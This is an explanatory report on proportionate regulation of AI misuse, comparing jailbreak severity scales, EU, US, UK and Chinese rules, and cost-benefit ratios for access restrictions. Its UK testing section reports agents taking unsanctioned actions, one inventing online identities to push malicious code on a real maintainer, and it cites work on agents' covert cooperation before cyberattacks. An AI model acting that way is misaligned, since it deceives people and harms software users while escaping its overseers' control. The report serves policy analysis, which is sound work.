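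There are good reasons not to leave the scoring to developers. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, tests models for many of them before release. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which he wrote with co-authors, reports that the companies listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings, decide alone when to update their guardrails and don't guarantee that they will act. A company that scores jailbreaks on its own scale can still do all of this. Government scoring has a different problem, because officials may be reluctant to give a jailbreak a low score after their department has acted on it.

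### What has happened to the two scales

By the end of November, neither scale had become a common standard. The closest successor is a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 10 November 2026) reports that the proposal considers how much ability an attacker gains, how broad the jailbreak is and how easy it is to deploy. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. The Forum's members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the proposal may well build on the June draft, but the resemblance doesn't prove it.

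Ferreira compares the Forum's system to CVSS, the standard that security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* had already compared Anthropic's draft to CVSS, as well as to EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC, which helps an organisation decide how urgently to act on one. The security industry developed these two systems alongside CVSS because a team can't decide which flaws to fix first from a severity score alone. A jailbreak scale will probably have the same limitation. Discoverability gives some indication of how likely an attack is, but neither Anthropic nor CNAS estimates how many people want to carry one out.

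The US government has given no public sign of adopting the CNAS scale. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models' abilities, but Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, report that it decided not to release the document. Developers therefore can't find out in advance how serious a new jailbreak must be for the government to order another suspension.

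## How laws scale duties to deployment and access

A proportionate rule imposes duties that rise with the expected harm and restricts people no more than its aim requires. The directive that took Claude Fable 5 offline did poorly on the second point because it was about foreign nationals but ended up cutting off every customer.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, scales duties more carefully. It bans AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent. Its preamble calls the ban proportionate because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented. Providers whose tools have another purpose need only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

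Most AI rules have to cover many kinds of harm, so legislators use quantities that are easier to check than expected harm.

### What regulators measure instead of risk

| Quantity | Where it appears | What it captures about attackers' access | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of use | The EU AI Act's high-risk list | Who could profit from corrupting the system, such as a job applicant | People who use a general-purpose system for something its provider never intended |
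| Training compute | EU, California and New York laws | Almost nothing | Whether the weights are on a guarded server or a public website |
| Capability | Developers' safety policies; US guidance | What an attacker could do once they had access | How hard it is to get access |
| Release condition | China's draft export controls; parts of the EU image ban | Who can reach the model, and whether the provider can withdraw it | How well the identity checks and guardrails work |
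| Number of users | EU rules on very large platforms and general-purpose models | How many account holders might misuse the system | Downloads, resold accounts and small groups with relaxed guardrails |

Training compute is a popular basis for rules because a developer can calculate it before release. But a company that distils a stronger model can get similar abilities with much less compute, and publishing the weights doesn't change the compute figure. Anterola and colleagues guess that the same model adds over 400 times as much harm with open weights as under trusted access. Even if that ratio were ten times too high, open weights would still add over 40 times as much harm, and a rule based on compute alone wouldn't account for the difference.

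Size is also a poor guide to which models are dangerous. In 2024, Schuett, Williams and colleagues estimated in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* that developers had publicly released at least 180 models with tens of billions of parameters, and thought that few, if any, posed serious risks. They still suggested using compute, along with tests of dangerous abilities, to identify some models that guidance should cover. Compute works reasonably well for deciding which developers a regulator should question, but much less well for deciding what they must do.

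### The EU AI Act's tiers

The European Commission describes the AI Act as a set of risk-based rules for specific uses of AI. The Act bans a few practices, sets strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, requires some other systems to disclose that they are AI, and leaves most uses alone.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were late. Under the European Commission's current timeline, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery.

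Classifying systems by use works well for threats to the system itself. A recruitment chatbot reads text from applicants who want to influence it, and the Act will require its provider to protect it against manipulated inputs and corrupted training data. Providers of high-risk systems must also assess foreseeable misuse. But the coding company's agent probably falls outside the high-risk list, because writing software isn't a listed use, even though the agent can run commands and read private code. The Omnibus also ties the definition of a safety component to the provider's intended purpose, so an attacker's purpose doesn't affect that classification.

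The image ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, deals with attackers more directly. It covers systems made to produce the banned material, including child sexual abuse material, and other systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lack adequate safeguards. Under the preamble, those safeguards must account for foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". A provider therefore has to plan for someone who rewords a request, but apparently not for someone who retrains the model.

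That is a sensible limit for a hosted image generator, whose users can't alter the weights. It is less suitable for a downloadable one, because anyone can share a retrained copy. Under the preamble, the release strategy also matters when people have already got around the safeguards, so a provider that has published its weights may have to do less to correct the problem than one that still controls the system. This is realistic, but it would create a poor incentive unless regulators also expected stronger safeguards before an open release.

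### The EU code for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the provider must then assess and reduce that risk. The Commission can also designate other models, based partly on how many businesses and individuals use them.

A code of practice from July 2025 explains how providers can comply with the Act. The code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign it still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter the clearest account at that time of how the EU expected leading developers to test and secure their models.

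The code requires signatories to produce much of what a threat model contains. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, they must develop scenarios showing how each systemic risk could occur in the real world. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

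The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also lists sources of risk for signatories to examine, including the release strategy, the number of users, and how easily someone could remove the guardrails or steal the model. It also lists the number, capacity and motivation of the malicious actors who might misuse the model, which is close to the estimate of attackers that a threat modeller needs.

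For security, signatories must name the threat actors they intend to stop, including insiders. ASIS International lists the code's requirements against insiders: background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights, training in recognising insider threats, isolated environments for running models, and checks for tampering with training data. A signatory could therefore be specific about whom it expects to keep out of its servers but vague about who might open an account.

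The code requires signatories to base decisions about "model development, release, and use" on whether the assessed risks are acceptable, according to the measure quoted by the Future of Life Institute (2025). A company could decide that a model is safe enough for its own staff but not for a public API.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both laws concern catastrophic risk. Anterola and colleagues summarise the threshold as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

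In California, the damage has to come from a single incident to meet the threshold. Suppose criminals use an AI model to commit 100,000 frauds that cost victims $20,000 each. The total loss is $2 billion, but no single fraud comes near the threshold. The law therefore addresses rare disasters, while most of the harm in Anterola and colleagues' cyber estimate comes from common attacks by low-skilled criminals. This choice is defensible because other laws already punish fraud, but a developer that modelled only catastrophic risk would leave out most of its attackers.

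SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, secure unreleased weights, and manage risks from using their models internally.

The law also addresses the debate about marginal risk. It doesn't count information that a model provides if people could find much the same information in a source other than an AI model of this general kind. A developer can therefore point to a textbook but not to a competitor's chatbot, which prevents each release from lowering the standard for the next one.

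SB 53 is weaker than the EU code on stolen model weights. It requires a developer to report a theft as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, and by then the thief may have had the model for months. Signatories to the EU code report a serious breach of this kind within five days, which gives officials time to warn likely targets.

### American federal guidance and orders

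NIST's draft guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, is closer to an ordinary threat model than either state law is. In the draft, first published in July 2024 and revised in January 2025, NIST asks developers to identify who might misuse a model and how, to protect the weights from theft, and to check before deployment that they can manage the risk. The guidance is voluntary, and its definition of covered models came from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

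Schuett and colleagues proposed making the first draft more proportionate. Developers of the most capable models would follow more extensive practices, developers of weaker models would follow lighter ones, and open models would be treated separately. They also advised against deciding whether to deploy a model by comparing a risk estimate with a fixed limit, and preferred to include thresholds based on what the model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate. That is good advice because estimates of expected harm vary widely, but a capability threshold does not account for access unless the judgement on safeguards covers it.

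The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which can reduce the damage from misuse without restricting access to AI. Other federal measures have affected access more directly. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos.

Tucker (2026) reported in August, in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, that many details of a new process between the White House and AI companies were confidential. The resulting framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal site Lawfare, that it is therefore unclear which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with other governments.

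Officials have a reason to keep some tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but that reason doesn't justify hiding which models the framework covers. Without that information, outsiders can't judge whether the restrictions are proportionate, and a new company can't tell whether it will need approval.

### Compulsory testing in the UK

The UK has no law requiring developers to have their models tested before release. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system in July but did not rule out legislation. He told Parliament that AISI already gets early access to the main new models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

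An incident in AISI's testing has added to the pressure for a law. In 122 runs over four days in July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and tried unsuccessfully to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, so the results apply to a deployment that ordinary customers don't have.

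eWeek points out that a compulsory test would have to specify whether it covers the model alone or an agent with tools, credentials and network access. Legislators would have to settle this before a test could tell them much about misuse. A company could pass with a text-only version and later connect the same model to a customer's servers. A law could avoid this by requiring a new test whenever a change in deployment gives users or outsiders substantially more access.

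### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and future open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

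Unlike compute thresholds, the draft thus distinguishes between whoever runs the servers, who may be able to copy the weights, and API customers, who can't. This distinction is proportionate if the aim is to keep the technology in China.

The commerce ministry says it also aims to prevent misuse, but the draft is less suited to that. A foreign criminal can misuse a model through an API, as the cases involving Claude Code showed, and can download any model that is already public. The American directive in June had the opposite fault, because it treated a foreigner who typed questions into a chat app much like one who might take the technology itself.

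### When restricting capabilities is warranted

All these rules restrict access to some degree, but a government could often act later instead, by limiting the damage or punishing the offender. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) ask when it is right to restrict the capability itself. Their examples come from early chatbots and image generators, but the argument doesn't depend on them. They published an updated version with Moritz von Knebel in a journal in 2025.

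One way to analyse misuse is to divide it into three stages. Someone first obtains the capabilities they need, then uses them to cause harm, and afterwards society responds. For a fake intimate image, a developer could block the request, a social network could stop the image from spreading, or a court could punish the person who made it.

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer the later stages. Early restrictions tend to block more innocent people because a developer often sees only a question that a criminal and a security professional might both ask, while a court knows what someone did with the model's output. Most societies deal with crime mainly by punishing it, although they also restrict the ingredients of chemical weapons, and some drones have built-in limits on where they can fly.

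They consider limits on capabilities most justified under some or all of these conditions:

- The harm would be especially severe.
- Later measures would not work well enough.
- The restriction can hit misuse without affecting many legitimate users.

Nuclear weapons are difficult to defend against and retaliation is dangerous, so governments try to prevent other countries from getting them at all. Phishing emails written for a particular victim are harder to restrict because they look much like marketing. For those, Anderljung and Hazell suggest keeping the model behind an API and investigating users whose requests repeatedly look suspicious.

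They also compare costs and benefits using two ratios. The Value Ratio is the harm from misuse divided by the value of legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio measures how much more a restriction reduces misuse than legitimate use. (Their written definition inverts this ratio, but a high ratio is good in their equation and the rest of their argument.) Multiplying the two gives the harm prevented for each dollar of legitimate value lost.

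A blunt restriction can be proportionate for one threat and excessive for another. Suppose that misuse of a model causes $10 million of harm a year and legitimate use is worth $1 billion, so the Value Ratio is 0.01. A filter that stops 90% of the misuse but also blocks 5% of legitimate use has a Targetedness Ratio of 18. It prevents $9 million of harm at a cost of $50 million, so the product of the two ratios is 0.18. If misuse caused $1 billion of harm instead, the same filter would prevent $900 million at the same cost, and the product would be 18.

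The number of misuses is part of the Value Ratio, so the ratio depends on an estimate of attackers' access. A developer that expects 100 attackers when 1,000 can get access will underestimate the case for restricting the model by a factor of ten, if the attackers are otherwise alike.

The capabilities needed for misuse include things other than AI. In 2021, two researchers reversed one setting in a drug-discovery program and within hours had a list of over 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be toxic. They had built the program from public data and software, so limiting access to one company's model would not have stopped others from doing the same. Anderljung and Hazell would put such models behind an API with an approval process for legitimate researchers, but they think controls on making and buying the chemicals probably matter more.

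### Objections to rules on access

Access rules burden many people who have done nothing wrong. Anderljung and Hazell accept this and add that if academics lose access to the strongest models, society also becomes worse at finding those models' faults. A regulator can reduce the burden by choosing measures that most users never notice, such as keeping records that allow investigators to trace misuse, though even these reduce privacy. The burden is hardest to justify where an attacker can easily switch to an open model, because the rule then restricts mostly honest people.

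In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that limits on access can't solve AI misuse, because other developers soon reach the same abilities. Toner proposes using the months before that happens as an "adaptation buffer" in which society prepares its defences. This is a strong objection to permanent restrictions and a good argument for temporary ones, provided that someone uses the time to prepare. A proportionate access rule could have an expiry date, after which the government would have to show that the restriction still prevented harm.

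These laws may also benefit large firms, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff. SB 53 partly addresses this by reserving its main duties for developers with high revenue, and the Omnibus does so by extending simplified procedures to more small and medium-sized companies. But exemptions by company size create a security gap, because the harm depends on the model and its users rather than the developer's revenue. A small developer can publish a model that attackers download a million times. It would be more proportionate to reduce small firms' paperwork while still requiring them to assess dangerous releases.

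Access rules may also concentrate power in the companies and officials who decide who gets access. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges this risk for blanket or permanent restrictions and favours milder ones, such as giving defenders access first. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help too.

Rules about release can also fail to cover what happens before it. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors". In *We can't trust them completely*, Gioino (2026) reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said companies had often not deployed safeguards on models they use internally. An insider, or an intruder who takes over an employee's account, may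 therefore reach a more dangerous version than any customer can.

The July breach of Hugging Face began in an internal evaluation at OpenAI, so a rule triggered by public release would not have applied. OpenAI reported the breach to the European AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, which also cites doubts about whether American state laws would cover similar events.

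Defenders of the current rules can answer that internal use gives far fewer people access to a model. For this reason, Anterola and colleagues estimate that internal use adds close to zero cyber harm. But that figure is a guess about outside attackers and excludes harm that a company or its employees might cause with their own model.

The law has also started to cover internal use. In April 2025, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. Since then, SB 53 has required large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU code's decisions on "use" can apply before a public release. These duties answer part of the Brennan Center's criticism, but they rely on the developer's own assessment, which the public may never see.

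### Does any law require an estimate of attackers' access?

None of these laws explicitly requires a developer to state how many attackers it expects to reach its model, by what routes, and why. The EU code comes closest, because signatories must give the AI Office a report that justifies their decision to proceed and describes the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A careful signatory would include an estimate of access, but a less careful one could describe a scenario in which "a malicious actor" gets past the guardrails without saying how many such people it expects.

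SB 53 gives developers even more discretion. They can base their frameworks on their models' capabilities and safeguards without discussing how often impostors pass their identity checks. NIST's draft recommends considering who might misuse a model, but following it is voluntary.

One argument against adding such a duty is that a published estimate could help attackers find the weakest route. Anderljung and Hazell note that some controls work best when few people know the details, as with the location of speed cameras. A developer could give the details to a regulator and publish only the classes of attacker it expects to stop. SB 53 already allows developers to redact their frameworks for security reasons.

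Companies might also submit guesses that suit them, particularly if a low estimate earned them lighter duties. To discourage this, a regulator could require the estimate without making it a test that the developer must pass, and ask for the evidence behind each figure.

The coding company could fit such a statement on a page. It would assume that every tier of attacker can open a chat account. It would report that 10,000 people at vetted firms hold keys to the less restricted model and that about ten keys probably leak each year. It would also name the attackers it expects to keep away from its weights. It would give the date and result of the latest test beside each claim, or say that the claim is untested.
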